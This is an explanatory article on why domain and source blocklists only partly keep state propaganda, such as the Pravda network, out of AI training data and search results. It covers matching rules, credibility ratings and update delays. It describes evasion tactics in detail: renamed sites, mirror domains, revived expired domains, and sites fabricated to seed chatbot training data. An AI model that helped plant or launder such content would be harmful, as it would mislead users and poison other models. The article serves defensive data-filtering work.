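# Limits of domain and source blocklists for filtering AI training data and web search results

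## What source blocklists are and where they are applied

A source blocklist is a list of websites from which a developer excludes every page, regardless of its content. Developers of large language models (programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing) use blocklists when they assemble pretraining data, the text, mostly web pages, from which a model first learns. They also use them in retrieval, when the system fetches web pages to help the model answer a user's question. Many lists cover pornography, spam and malware, and some also include sites that spread false news or state propaganda.

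Source blocklists are appealing because looking up an address in a list takes almost no computing, and nobody has to judge the text. But because they check only the address, they can miss the same text when it appears at another address.

Much of the evidence on this weakness concerns one operation, the Pravda network. In February 2024 VIGINUM, the French state's watchdog for foreign interference online, exposed this group of pro-Kremlin websites, which it called Portal Kombat, and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT firm in Russian-occupied Crimea. The European Union sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing. They produce no original content and instead republish, in bulk, posts from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026). That dataset, from the Finnish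 research company CheckFirst, holds more than 15 million articles from 88 websites in 47 languages, over twice as many articles as its previous version. Some of the republished outlets are themselves under sanctions, and *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how the network helps them reach readers abroad again. The operators have changed domains over the years, and DFRLab and CheckFirst have found chatbots citing their pages.

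### The parts of a web address

In the URL https://news.example.com/world/grain.html, example.com is the registered domain, the part that someone buys. The owner can add any number of subdomains in front of it, such as news.example.com, for free and without asking anyone. /world/grain.html is the path, which leads to a folder or a single page on the site.

An entry on a blocklist can name a domain, a subdomain or a path, and this choice determines how much it blocks. *Server tools*, Anthropic's documentation for the web tools it offers with its Claude models, gives a typical set of rules. An entry for example.com also covers docs.example.com, but an entry for docs.example.com covers neither example.com nor api.example.com. For web search, an entry may include a path, so example.com/blog covers every post under that folder. The tool that fetches a single page compares only domains, so any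 entries with paths that a customer copies from a search list will have no effect there.

The Pravda network shows why it often makes sense to block a whole registered domain. According to ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, the network runs on a central domain with dozens of subdomains. One entry for that domain blocks all of them, including any that the operators add later. A list of individual subdomains would miss each new one until someone added it.

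### From crawl to trained model

Training data begins with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive, instead of running their own crawler. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* puts the archive's monthly releases at roughly 2 billion items each. A website can guide crawlers with two files. Its robots.txt file states which parts of the site they may visit, though they can ignore it, and its sitemap lists the site's pages. DFRLab attributes the presence of Pravda pages in Common Crawl partly to how the Pravda network sets up these files. Common Crawl saves a page's raw code without running its scripts, so it captured little or no content from many pages of Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that spreads state media material.

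A blocklist could tell the crawler which sites to skip. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the opposite approach, choosing where the crawler starts. To collect scientific documents, the developers pointed their own crawler mainly at academic sites and paper repositories. For ordinary web pages, they relied on Common Crawl. Developers who do this don't choose which sites are crawled, so they have to apply any blocklist to the archived pages.

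*Olmo 3* describes the later steps and reports how many documents remained. The developers extracted the readable text from 104 releases of Common Crawl, up to the end of 2024, which left 252.6 billion documents. They first removed spam and adult sites with a URL blocklist. They then filtered for length, odd symbols, repetition and stock spam phrases, and used a classifier to keep only documents with English text. Together, these steps left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, reduced this to 9.7 billion. After sorting these by topic and quality and mixing in other sources, the developers trained on 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

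Other projects also apply the blocklist early in the pipeline. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual dataset, applies it to the archive files before text extraction, which avoids extracting text from pages that would be discarded. In *FLUX* (2026), the second of 13 stages checks each page's registered domain against UT1, a public blocklist from a university in Toulouse, before any filter examines the text. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German model, also uses UT1 and mentions fake news among the categories it excludes.

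The same blocklist can give different results depending on whether it runs before or after deduplication. Suppose a listed site and an unlisted one carry nearly the same article. If the blocklist runs first, as in *Olmo 3*, it removes the listed copy, and the unlisted copy stays in the data because deduplication no longer has a match for it. If deduplication ran first, it would keep only one copy, which in *Olmo 3* is the one with the latest crawl date. If that were the listed copy, the blocklist would then remove it, leaving no copy in the data.

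### From question to answer

According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, or on something outside its training data, and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. To search, Claude writes a query, and the service runs it and returns results. Claude may repeat this several times before giving an answer with citations. OpenAI documents a similar loop, in which its reasoning models can also open a page from the results and look for a passage inside it.

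A list can act at four points along the way:

- In the search index, the stored catalogue of pages from which a search engine draws its results. A site missing from the index cannot turn up for anyone, but only the operator of the search engine can arrange that.
- On the results of a query, before they reach the model. This is what the blocking options in the commercial tools do.
- At the fetching of a page. The model may have the address from somewhere other than the search results, for instance from the user's own message.
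- On the citations, after the model has written its answer.

Blocking sites only at the citations is the weakest of these, because their text has already influenced the answer and the reader loses the means of spotting it. OpenAI distinguishes the citations a reader sees from the full list of addresses the model consulted, which it says is often longer. Anyone checking a retrieval blocklist should therefore look at the full list.

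The commercial tools also limit how long a customer's list can be. OpenAI accepts up to 100 blocked domains, Google Cloud sets a default limit of 2,000, and Anthropic returns an error when a long list makes the request too large. If each of the 88 Pravda websites had its own registered domain, they would take up 88 of OpenAI's 100 entries. Developers filtering training data don't face these limits because they run the lookup themselves.

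### Source, document and claim

A source blocklist filters documents by publisher. A content filter works on the text of each document, using keywords, comparison with known texts or a trained classifier. A narrative filter looks for a particular claim, however it is worded and whichever site it appears on. In an invented example, example.com, which is on the blocklist, falsely reports that the government of Norland has secretly sold the national grain reserve to pay for weapons. Five pages need filtering, and the content filter is the simplest kind, which removes documents that match a known false article.

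| Page | Status | Source blocklist | Content filter | Narrative filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The story on example.com | unwanted | removes | removes | removes |
| A word-for-word copy on an unlisted local news site | unwanted | keeps | removes | removes |
| A retelling in another language on a blog | unwanted | keeps | keeps | removes |
| A newspaper's fact-check that repeats the story to refute it | wanted | keeps | keeps | removes |
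| Football results on example.com | wanted | removes | keeps | keeps |

A trained classifier might catch the retelling, and a more careful narrative filter would distinguish refuting a claim from asserting it, and so keep the fact-check. A source blocklist can catch the copy and the retelling only if it also lists the local news site and the blog, which would block everything else they publish.

Real pipelines combine these units. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual European model whose developers reviewed the 300 most frequent web domains for each language and removed certain sources entirely. Because of Russian state propaganda, they then added a step for Russian text alone. They used a statistical method to sort the text into 200 topic clusters and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. This step filters documents by topic,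 regardless of publisher, so it is likely to delete an independent Russian newspaper's report on the war as well as one from state television.

Three fractions describe how well any such filter does:

- Coverage = unwanted documents removed / all unwanted documents.
- Over-blocking as a share of wanted documents = wanted documents removed / all wanted documents.
- Over-blocking as a share of removals = wanted documents removed / all documents removed.

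Of the five pages, the source blocklist removes one of the three unwanted ones, a coverage of 1/3. It also removes one of the two wanted pages, so over-blocking is 1/2, whether measured as a share of wanted pages or as a share of removals. The content filter has a coverage of 2/3 and no over-blocking. The narrative filter has full coverage but also removes one of the two wanted pages, which makes up 1/4 of its removals. The example is meant to show how the methods differ, and its numbers do not estimate real rates.

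The two measures of over-blocking differ greatly at realistic proportions of unwanted documents. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are unwanted, and a filter removes 900 of them along with 900 wanted ones. Coverage is 90%, and over-blocking is about 0.09% of the wanted documents but 50% of the removals. The first over-blocking figure matters to someone concerned about how much good text the model loses overall, and the second to a publisher wondering whether a place on the list is fair. An over-blocking figure is therefore of little use unless the report names the denominator.

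How much a source blocklist over-blocks depends on which documents count as "wanted". Someone who thinks nothing from a propaganda site belongs in a dataset will count the football results in the example as unwanted, so by definition the blocklist over-blocks nothing. Comparing a source blocklist with the other two methods therefore only makes sense if someone has judged each document without looking at where it came from.

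### Time and repair

A blocklist for training data can be compiled after the pages were crawled, because they remain in the archive. A developer who assembles a dataset in 2026 can filter crawls from 2022 using everything investigators have published since. Pravda sites that started before VIGINUM's report could pass for obscure news portals at the time, but anyone can now remove them from the old crawls. The number of articles that a blocklist entry removes also changes over time. DFRLab found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in all of Common Crawl in November 2024, and roughly 40,000 a year later.

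Once a model has been trained, a blocklist for its training data can no longer affect it. DFRLab argues that the only way to fix harmful material in a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) is to retrain it fully, which is very expensive. In *Olmo 3*, work on the base model took over 90% of the computing, so a full retrain would mean repeating most of the project's computing. DFRLab's claim may be too strong, since developers can also train a finished model further to correct particular answers, but they first have to know which answers are wrong.

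In January 2023 the Russian state outlet RT published an article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. According to DFRLab, Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave the opening to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the model completed the article almost word for word. The test cannot show how the text reached Meta, but adding RT to a training blocklist now would not change that model. Wrongly blocking a source affects a model for just as long, and is harder to notice because nobody sees the missing text. Developers can correct either mistake in the next model, provided the archive still holds the pages.

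A retrieval blocklist has to be accurate at the time of each search. If a site is so new that no investigator has described it, the list won't stop its pages from being used in answers. But correcting the list takes only one edit. Anthropic and OpenAI let customers send the list with a request, so a correction applies to the next search, although it doesn't change earlier answers. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) suggests a continually updated exclusion list of sites that investigators have attributed to malicious state actors.

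There is reason to set different thresholds for the two lists, because mistakes are easier to fix in retrieval than in training data. A developer can block a site from search results on suspicion and restore it the next day if the suspicion proves wrong. Removing a site from training data just as hastily keeps its pages out of everything the model learns, while too much caution about blocking leaves a false story in the model for its lifetime. A good retrieval list also does not make up for a poor training list, because when the model answers without searching, there are no results to block.

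## Choosing sources and setting the matching rule

Most developers base their blocklist on a list that somebody made for another purpose, such as keeping pupils away from pornography or measuring how much fake news people share, and they inherit that list's gaps.

### Whose judgement to use

*FLUX* used UT1, a public collection of blocklists sorted by theme. Schools usually use it to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022). Fabrice Prigent maintains it at the university in Toulouse and updates it two or three times a week. People and robots add entries, drawing on known indexes, search engines and the addresses already in the lists.

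Most of UT1 is pornography. Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017) lists category sizes as of October 2024, when the adult list had 4.6 million entries and the fake news list had 1,085. The adult list had about 2 million domains in January 2020. The only stated criterion for the fake news list is that the sites provide fake news. A project that reports excluding fake news by filtering with UT1 has therefore excluded about a thousand sites.

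Some of the lists are not meant for blocking. One contains websites suitable for children under ten, and another contains 2,904 educational sites that Prigent offers to French libraries as a whitelist. There are also lists of banks, cooking sites and 4,574 press sites. Anyone who loads every folder as a blocklist will exclude all of these. Prigent warns of mistakes and asks users to email him corrections, and RefinedWeb's developers corrected their own blocklist before using it to build their large web dataset. *WanJuan-CC* (Jin, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compiled a much longer list, of about 13 million unsafe domains, and still added a list of unsafe words and two classifiers, for toxic and pornographic text.

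Developers can get credibility ratings for news sites from organisations such as NewsGuard, an American company. Its analysts score each site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, including whether it publishes false content, corrects errors and separates news from opinion. Sites scoring below 60 count as unreliable. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, the analysts contact publishers before releasing a rating and give them a chance to resolve problems. The catalogue had 8,178 domains in late 2022 and now covers about 35,000 sources, but it is proprietary. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, but NewsGuard let the researchers print only five of its scores. A developer who builds a blocklist from NewsGuard's ratings may therefore be unable to publish it for others to check.

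Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, rates both factual accuracy and political bias. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) used its ratings of around 8,000 domains in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. A higher score on its ten-point scale for factual reporting means worse reporting, and *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* treats sites that score 7 or more as unreliable. NewsGuard's scale runs in the opposite direction, so anyone merging the two sets of ratings has to reverse one scale first.

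Lin and colleagues found that the raters broadly agree on which sites are better than others. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. The lower end of that range is fairly weak, and some of the agreement is built in because one of the six sets, the Iffy index, consists of sites to which Media Bias/Fact Check had already given low credibility ratings.

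A blocklist also needs a cut-off, and raters agree less about which sites fall below it. Lin and colleagues applied NewsGuard's threshold, rescaled to 0.60, to the other ratings. Of the domains scored by a group of professional fact-checkers, 80% fell below the threshold, compared with only 29% of those scored by Ad Fontes Media, a company whose analysts rate individual articles. The comparison exaggerates the disagreement, because 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 domains were hyperpartisan or fake news sites. But raters also disagree about the same site. The fact-checkers gave the *Chicago Tribune* 0.58 and Ad Fontes gave it 0.90, so the choice of rater determines whether a 0.60 threshold removes a large American newspaper from the data.

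Combining ratings reduces the influence of any one rater. Lin and colleagues produced one score for each of 11,520 domains. No rater had covered them all, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the missing ratings, then calculated the score that best captured what the ratings had in common. They had to leave NewsGuard's ratings out of the published score. The other five sets contain 9,714 entries in total, including duplicates, so at least 1,806 of the domains were rated only by NewsGuard. The published scores for those domains are based almost entirely on estimates.

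Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* averages dozens of existing lists and covers 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, had to convert very different lists to one scale, and some of the conversions are crude. It gave a 0 to every site on an Italian blacklist of hoaxers and a 1 to all 892 domains from a ranking of world universities, although a university's domain may also host students' personal pages.

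Lists of state media, sanctions lists and researchers' lists of influence operations contain sites that credibility raters may never have looked at. The compiler of a state media list has to decide whether public funding is enough, or whether the government must control what the outlet publishes. Sanctions usually name companies, broadcasters and people, so someone has to identify their domains. The EU sanctioned TigerWeb and its founder, for example, but a developer who wants the addresses of the Pravda sites needs a dataset like CheckFirst's. Sometimes a public body has already identified the domains, and *TildeOpen LLM* used a regulator's list. Researchers' lists leave out any site that nobody has yet linked to an operation.

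### What puts a site on the list

A developer can list sites because they publish falsehoods, because a state controls them, because they break the law or because investigators have attributed them to an operation. Each criterion gives a different list. Lin and colleagues give Natural News, a privately run American site, the lowest possible combined score, 0.00, but it would not belong on a list of state media. Voice of America, which the US government funds, could appear on a list of state media without publishing anything false. A pirate library of medical textbooks breaks the law, but its text is mostly accurate.

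Identifying who runs a source can catch sources that credibility ratings miss. In *Disambiguating Disinformation*, Erhardt and Pentland (2021) discuss 556 Twitter accounts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran before the 2016 American election. The five most active posed as news outlets, including two local American ones called DailySanFran and KansasDailynews. None of the five appeared on popular watch lists for fake news, possibly because they attracted little attention. Erhardt and Pentland note that popular lists usually had fewer than a thousand sources and also missed many niche or short-lived domains.

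The right criterion depends on what the developer wants to prevent. If a model might repeat false medical advice, credibility ratings are a sensible start, and it doesn't matter who owns the site. If a government might be trying to shape the model's answers, attribution fits better, because an operation can publish plenty of true stories to make the false ones believable. Many lists will need more than one criterion. Recording the reason and date for each entry then lets someone review only the sanctioned sites when the sanctions change.

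#### Piracy sites in the EU's code of practice

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a blocklist based on illegality, and public authorities decide what goes on it. Companies that sign the code use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. They commit to keeping their web crawlers away from websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) recognise as "persistently and repeatedly infringing" copyright on a commercial scale. Under the code, an EU web page is to link to the relevant national lists.

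The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) limited the commitment to "reasonable efforts" and to domains with "no substantial legitimate uses". The final text drops both phrases, so the commitment is firmer and can cover a site that also has lawful uses, provided that an authority has recognised its infringement as persistent.

Rights holders objected to relying on official recognition. *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, by the Swedish group Rättighetsalliansen, argued that there are so many pirate services, and court cases take so long, that AI companies could still get essentially all the books, music and films they wanted from sites no court had dealt with. The final text keeps the recognition condition, so the objection still applies. Culture Action Europe's *Final AI Code of Practice published* also criticised the "commercial scale" condition for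 implying that non-commercial piracy is acceptable.

The list is also limited by geography. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, runs an international database of infringing sites, and its *Operating procedures* describes how countries contribute. In Brazil, an inspection authority at the national film agency assesses applications to list a site. Companies that sign the EU code have not committed to avoiding a site that only Brazil has listed.

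The commitment also leaves a gap for developers who don't run their own crawlers. It covers crawlers that a company uses or has someone use on its behalf, and it depends on a site's status at the time of crawling. On a plain reading, it does not require a developer to remove pirate sites from Common Crawl's archive, which Common Crawl collects for everyone. Copyright law still applies to that text, and signing the code does not amount to complying with that law.

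A list of this kind is likely to have few wrong entries but low coverage, because each entry requires an official decision. UT1's list of sites for pirated software and media had 1,507 entries in October 2024, and none of them needed a court's approval. A developer who wants to avoid pirated text in general, not only to meet the commitment, would also need lists like UT1's.

### How much of a site to block

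The choice between listing a registered domain, a subdomain or a path matters most on sites that many publishers share. Suppose example.com is a blogging host with a million pages by thousands of authors. One author has a gardening blog at garden.example.com with 2,000 pages, 500 of which are war propaganda in a folder called /war. Every other page on the host is wanted. Listing garden.example.com/war removes only the 500 unwanted pages. Listing garden.example.com also removes 1,500 wanted pages, and listing example.com removes all 999,500 wanted pages on the host.

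| Entry | Pages removed | Wanted pages removed | Over-blocking as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| example.com | 1,000,000 | 999,500 | 99.95% |
| garden.example.com | 2,000 | 1,500 | 75% |
| garden.example.com/war | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The path entry is the easiest to evade, even though it looks best, because it stops working if the author renames the folder. The subdomain entry would survive that change, but it wouldn't cover a second blog that the author opened on the same host. Only an entry for the whole host would cover the second blog, and it would also block everyone else's pages. A reasonable rule is to block the largest part of an address that the unwanted publisher controls. For the Pravda network, that is its central domain. On a blogging host, it is usually the author's subdomain or folder.

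UT1 allows for this by keeping separate lists of domains and URLs. According to Abadji and colleagues, the URLs allow filtering on websites that host user content, such as social networks. In January 2020 the adult list had 68,212 URLs, about 3% of its entries. A pipeline that looks up only registered domains, as in *FLUX*, must either ignore these URLs and keep the unwanted sections, or shorten each one to its domain and block the entire host.

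Credibility ratings are little help with large hosts. Lin and colleagues set aside blogspot.com, wordpress.com, medium.com and nine other domains because they are not normally considered news sites. Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues excluded Facebook, YouTube and other platforms from *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) because their content is too varied for one label. On some sites, even matching by path won't work. UT1 separately lists 157 sites whose adult sections follow no clear structure, so separating their pages takes a content filter.

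The software that compares addresses can also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the list:

- A simple check for whether an address ends in example.com will also block notexample.com, which belongs to someone else. The match has to be exact or start after a dot.
- Taking the last two parts of an address as the registered domain works for example.com but not for example.co.uk, where it gives co.uk. Blocking that would remove a large part of the British web. The Public Suffix List, a free catalogue maintained by volunteers, shows where registered domains begin.
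- The same catalogue has an optional section for hosts such as github.io, whose users each get a subdomain. With that section switched on, the software treats every user's subdomain as a separate site. With it switched off, an entry meant for one user can become an entry for all of them.
- Paths need a consistent form, because the same page may appear in a crawl with and without a final slash, or with tracking codes at the end.

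A developer can catch most of these errors by running the matcher on a few dozen addresses with known answers before filtering anything.

### What to do with unrated sites

Even the largest credibility catalogues cover a small part of the web. UT1's adult list alone has over 190 times as many entries as there are domains in Science Feedback's combined scores. Most addresses in a crawl will therefore have no rating, and the filter needs a default for them. Default-allow keeps every site that nobody has rated as bad, while default-deny keeps only sites that somebody has rated as good, which makes the list an allowlist.

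A rule for choosing sources can be a single number that is easy to overlook. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for the 2025 edition of TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems organised by the American standards institute NIST. For a given news article, the system generates questions a careful reader might ask, such as who owns the publisher, searches a collection of web pages for answers, and writes a report on how far to trust the article. For each question, it examines the top 100 documents and uses the three highest-ranked ones that a language model classifies as relevant and whose domain scores at least 0.7 in the ratings from Lin and colleagues.

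Alwasiak and colleagues gave every domain missing from those ratings a score of 0.0, so no unrated site can pass the trust filter, which requires at least 0.7. If a filter keeps domains with a score of at least *t* and gives unrated ones a score of *u*, it works as an allowlist when *u* < *t* and as a blocklist when *u* ≥ *t*. Changing only the default score, from 0.0 to 0.7, would have let in every unrated site.

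The default also gives an unknown site the same score as the worst known one, so a small-town newspaper or specialist journal that no news rater has covered gets 0.0, as Natural News does. Among rated sites, the threshold of 0.7 is fairly strict. *The Guardian* (0.75) and *HuffPost* (0.72) pass, while MSNBC (0.59) and Fox News (0.53) fail. Keßler and colleagues used the same ratings for news sites shared on Telegram and found a median score of 0.63, so this threshold would reject more than half of those sites. They set their boundary for "reliable" at 0.66, and Science Feedback suggests 0.6 for "generally reliable" on its scale.

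It is hard to tell how much the allowlist helped or harmed the TREC system, because Alwasiak and colleagues did not submit a version without the trust filter for comparison; they submitted only one version. Its reports generally received low scores for supporting the points that human assessors considered important, and Alwasiak and colleagues think the evidence often addressed the articles' claims only partly. They found that reordering the search results with a ranking model raised the average trust score of the domains. But unrated sites counted as 0.0, so that average can rise just because more results come from rated sites.

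Lin and colleagues made the opposite choice for one of their six sets. Because the Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, they gave every domain missing from it a score of 1. One of those domains was whatdoesitmean.com, which the fact-checkers had scored 0.00 and Media Bias/Fact Check 0.11. Default-allow rules typically fail this way, by letting a bad site through because one list doesn't include it.

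Vykopal and colleagues avoided choosing a default for unrated sites when they measured how often chatbots cite credible sources. They put some of these sites into broad categories, counting government websites and research publications as credible, for example, and excluded the rest from the calculation. If a chatbot cites 100 sources, of which 60 are credible, 10 are not and 30 are unrated, excluding the unrated ones gives a credibility rate of 60/70, or 86%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. This problem was greatest for Qwen Chat, which cited the highest proportion of unrated sources of the four chatbots tested. A filter can't set unrated sites aside in this way, because it has to either keep or drop each page.

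For pretraining data, default-allow is usually the only practical choice. An allowlist made from the combined ratings of Lin and colleagues could contain at most 11,520 domains, nearly all of them news sites, so the training data would include few forums, manuals or recipes. Ad Fontes mainly covers the United States, so an allowlist based on its ratings would also leave very little text in most languages other than English. Developers can instead review the unrated sites that contribute the most text, much as *TildeOpen LLM* did. Science Feedback offers predicted ratings for more than 700,000 domains, based on the links between sites, which could help developers decide what to review first.

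Default-deny is more realistic in retrieval, where a handful of good pages may be enough to answer a question. It also blocks propaganda sites that are too new to have been rated. Its drawbacks are greatest for data voids, which are questions on which reliable sources have published little. For these, default-deny may return nothing, though default-allow may return mostly unreliable pages. A developer who chooses default-deny for such questions should have the system tell the user that it found no approved source, because otherwise the model may answer from its training data. An unrated local paper may also have the only good page on a local event, so it makes sense to use default-deny only for subjects where propaganda is common and to allow unrated sites for the rest.

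## Renamed sites, mirrors and revived domains

A blocklist covers only the addresses its compilers knew about when they last updated it. The operator of a listed site can get its pages back into datasets and search results by publishing them at an unlisted address. The operator can relaunch the site under a new name, put a full copy on a second domain, or buy an expired domain that already has a history.

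### Three ways back

Starting a website under a new name costs little. Poynter (2023) quotes Peter Benzoni, an analyst at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, who put the cost of a legitimate-looking website at "$20 and a WordPress subscription". The operators of CopyCop, a Russian operation separate from the Pravda network, created more than 300 websites in 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber, and investigators had not yet publicly documented many of them.

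A new site does not have to resemble the old one. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow company. The plans describe imitation encyclopedias and fake think tanks meant to influence search engines and AI training data. The proposals included a Wikipedia-style site about Armenia and hundreds of thousands of pages aimed at Germany. It is unclear how much of this the agency built, but a list of its known domains would not cover any of it.

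A mirror keeps the name and appearance of the original site and changes only the address. The EU banned RT on 2 March 2022. *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (Schafer, Benzoni and colleagues, 2024) found that RT's parent company registered swentr.site three days later. "Swentr" is "rtnews" backwards. Readers can see that they are on an RT site, but a filter that looks up rt.com finds no match. Reddit bans links to rt.com, but users posted links to swentr.site instead. In April 2026, DFRLab could still open the mirror throughout the EU, although several internet providers blocked rt.com.

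An expired domain's history can help it rank higher in search results. Schafer and colleagues found four domains, all at least a decade old, with pages that looked just like RT's. Their first owners had probably let the registrations lapse. Davidress.com had sold women's formal wear, billerexchange.com had processed payments, and buypainpills.net had apparently sold prescription painkillers. The original purpose of bkkbn.org is unknown.

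These domains are weak evidence that Russian state media buys up old addresses. Schafer and colleagues could not attribute them to RT and suggest they may be part of a scheme to manipulate search rankings. All four had a Chinese-language home page for what looked like an online lottery, with no way to click through to the RT pages. Someone who reviewed only the home page would therefore have missed the RT pages.

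Revived domains also cause over-blocking in old crawls. An undated entry for davidress.com would remove the dress shop's pages from a 2014 crawl as well as the RT copies from later ones. Losing a dress shop's pages hardly matters, but the same could happen to a local newspaper that closed and let its domain expire. A filter can avoid this by giving each entry a start date and comparing it with the crawl date. Allowlists have the opposite problem, because a domain's buyer may inherit the previous owner's good rating.

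### The Pravda network's domains

The Pravda network's operators have mostly used new domain names. VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes 193 sites in three sets. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers, covers the sites that followed in *Russian disinformation network “Pravda” grew bigger in the EU* (2024), as does DFRLab in *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide*.

| Period | Sites | Example or pattern |
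|---|---|---|
| 2013–2023 | 147 local news portals for Russia and Ukraine | crimea-news.com |
| April–December 2022 | 41 portals, mostly for Ukrainian cities | kherson-news.ru |
| 2023 | 5 portals for Western countries | pravda-fr.com |
| 20–26 March 2024 | Sites for at least 28 countries | pravda- and a country code |
| April–August 2024 | 27 portals for the Baltic states, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia and Ukrainian cities | latvia-news.com |
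| From autumn 2024 | One central domain, with 140 subdomains by early 2025 | francais.news-pravda.com |

The March 2024 sites appeared about six weeks after VIGINUM's report exposed the network, so a blocklist copied from that report would have missed all of them.

In autumn 2024 the operators moved to a single domain, news-pravda.com, and redirected visitors from older Pravda addresses to its subdomains. They added a subdomain for the United States the day before the presidential election and, four days later, others named after Trump, Macron, NATO and the EU. Another 28 followed between early December and early January, some in minority languages such as Welsh and Basque. The move made blocking much easier, since one blocklist entry could now replace dozens.

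The operators also post outside their own domains. IFTAS, which supports moderators of decentralised social networks, tracked their accounts on ActivityPub, the system behind Mastodon, for more than a year before November 2026. That month, according to IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026), the operators began creating accounts on servers that use the AT Protocol, the system behind Bluesky. They look for servers that let anyone register and may have no moderators. Other people run these servers, so a blocklist entry for news-pravda.com does not cover the posts, and blocking a whole server would also remove its other users' posts.

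### Why the published counts differ

Published counts of the Pravda network range from about 90 sites to several hundred. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) gives 87 sites, and Nelly P. counted 88 a year later. Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* (2025) reports 150 domains, and an April 2026 DFRLab article reports more than 150 websites. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, counted 182 in early 2025. DFRLab wrote of "several hundred" portals that winter.

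Much of the difference comes from what researchers count as a site. The American Sunlight Project counted both domains and subdomains, so news-pravda.com and its subdomains account for many of its 182 entries. VIGINUM's 193 sites date from before the move to subdomains, and nearly all needed their own registration.

Counts also depend on the date and on which older sites are included. Many of the Ukrainian portals from 2013 were already offline when VIGINUM listed them. DFRLab's *Russia's Pravda network in numbers* says that its data on Ukraine covers only ukraine.news-pravda.com, leaving out the sites for individual cities, the separatist sites and everything from earlier versions of the network. The CheckFirst collection behind the count of 88 starts in June 2023.

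The sets in the table add up to about 250 domains registered by the end of 2024 (193 + 28 + 27 + 1 = 249), assuming each of the 28 countries had its own domain in March 2024, as the naming pattern suggests. With the 140 subdomains, the total is nearly 390 addresses, which fits DFRLab's "several hundred".

A retrieval blocklist mainly needs an entry for news-pravda.com, plus entries for any older portals still online. A training blocklist needs all of the roughly 250 domains, including dead ones, because a 2023 crawl contains pages from pravda-fr.com and none from the later subdomains. To handle redirects during retrieval, the fetching tool should check both the address it requests and the one it ends up at against the blocklist.

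Broad matching rules can block unrelated sites. Blocking every domain that contains "pravda", the Russian word for truth, would remove pravda.org.pl, a Polish fact-checking site in EDMO's network. Filters also need the Public Suffix List to handle entries such as lenta.kharkiv.ua, because many unrelated organisations have sites under kharkiv.ua.

### What a delay lets through

A new domain gets past the list until someone finds it and adds it. Suppose that operators start *r* new domains a day and use each one for *L* days, and that the list's compilers add each domain *D* days after it starts. At any time, *rL* domains are active, and the *rD* youngest of them are not yet on the list. For *D* no greater than *L*, the unlisted share is:

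*rD* / *rL* = *D* / *L*

With *D* = 30 and *L* = 180, the share is 30/180, so about 17% of active domains are unlisted at any time.

This assumes that new domains appear at a steady rate, that they all have the same lifetime and delay, and that the compilers eventually find every one. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If they never find a share *m* of the domains, the unlisted share rises to *m* + (1 − *m*) × *D*/*L*. With *m* = 10%, it rises from 17% to 25%.

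The steady rate is also unrealistic for the Pravda network, whose operators start domains in batches. At the end of the week in March 2024, a list based on VIGINUM's report covered none of the newest sites, whatever the average over the year. If operators abandon a domain as soon as it is listed, *L* shrinks to *D* and every active domain is unlisted. So far, the Pravda operators have not done this. They have kept news-pravda.com for about two years, although investigators have named it many times.

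The formula also counts domains, whereas a developer cares about pages. A delay in blocking a new site can do harm even early on, because automated copying can quickly fill the site with pages. VIGINUM counted 1,687 articles on pravda-de.com on 24 June 2023, the day after the site's first article appeared. By 19 September, nearly five months before VIGINUM's report named them, the five Western portals had published 152,464 articles.

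For training data, developers can use a list that is newer than the crawl. If the list is dated *T* days after the crawl, it omits only those active domains that were less than *D* − *T* days old when the crawl took place. The unlisted share therefore falls to (*D* − *T*)/*L*, and to zero once *T* reaches *D*.

| Age of the crawl when the list was made | Unlisted share if all domains are found | Unlisted share if 10% are never found |
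|---|---|---|
| 0 days, as in live search | 17% | 25% |
| 15 days | 8% | 17.5% |
| 30 days or more | 0% | 10% |

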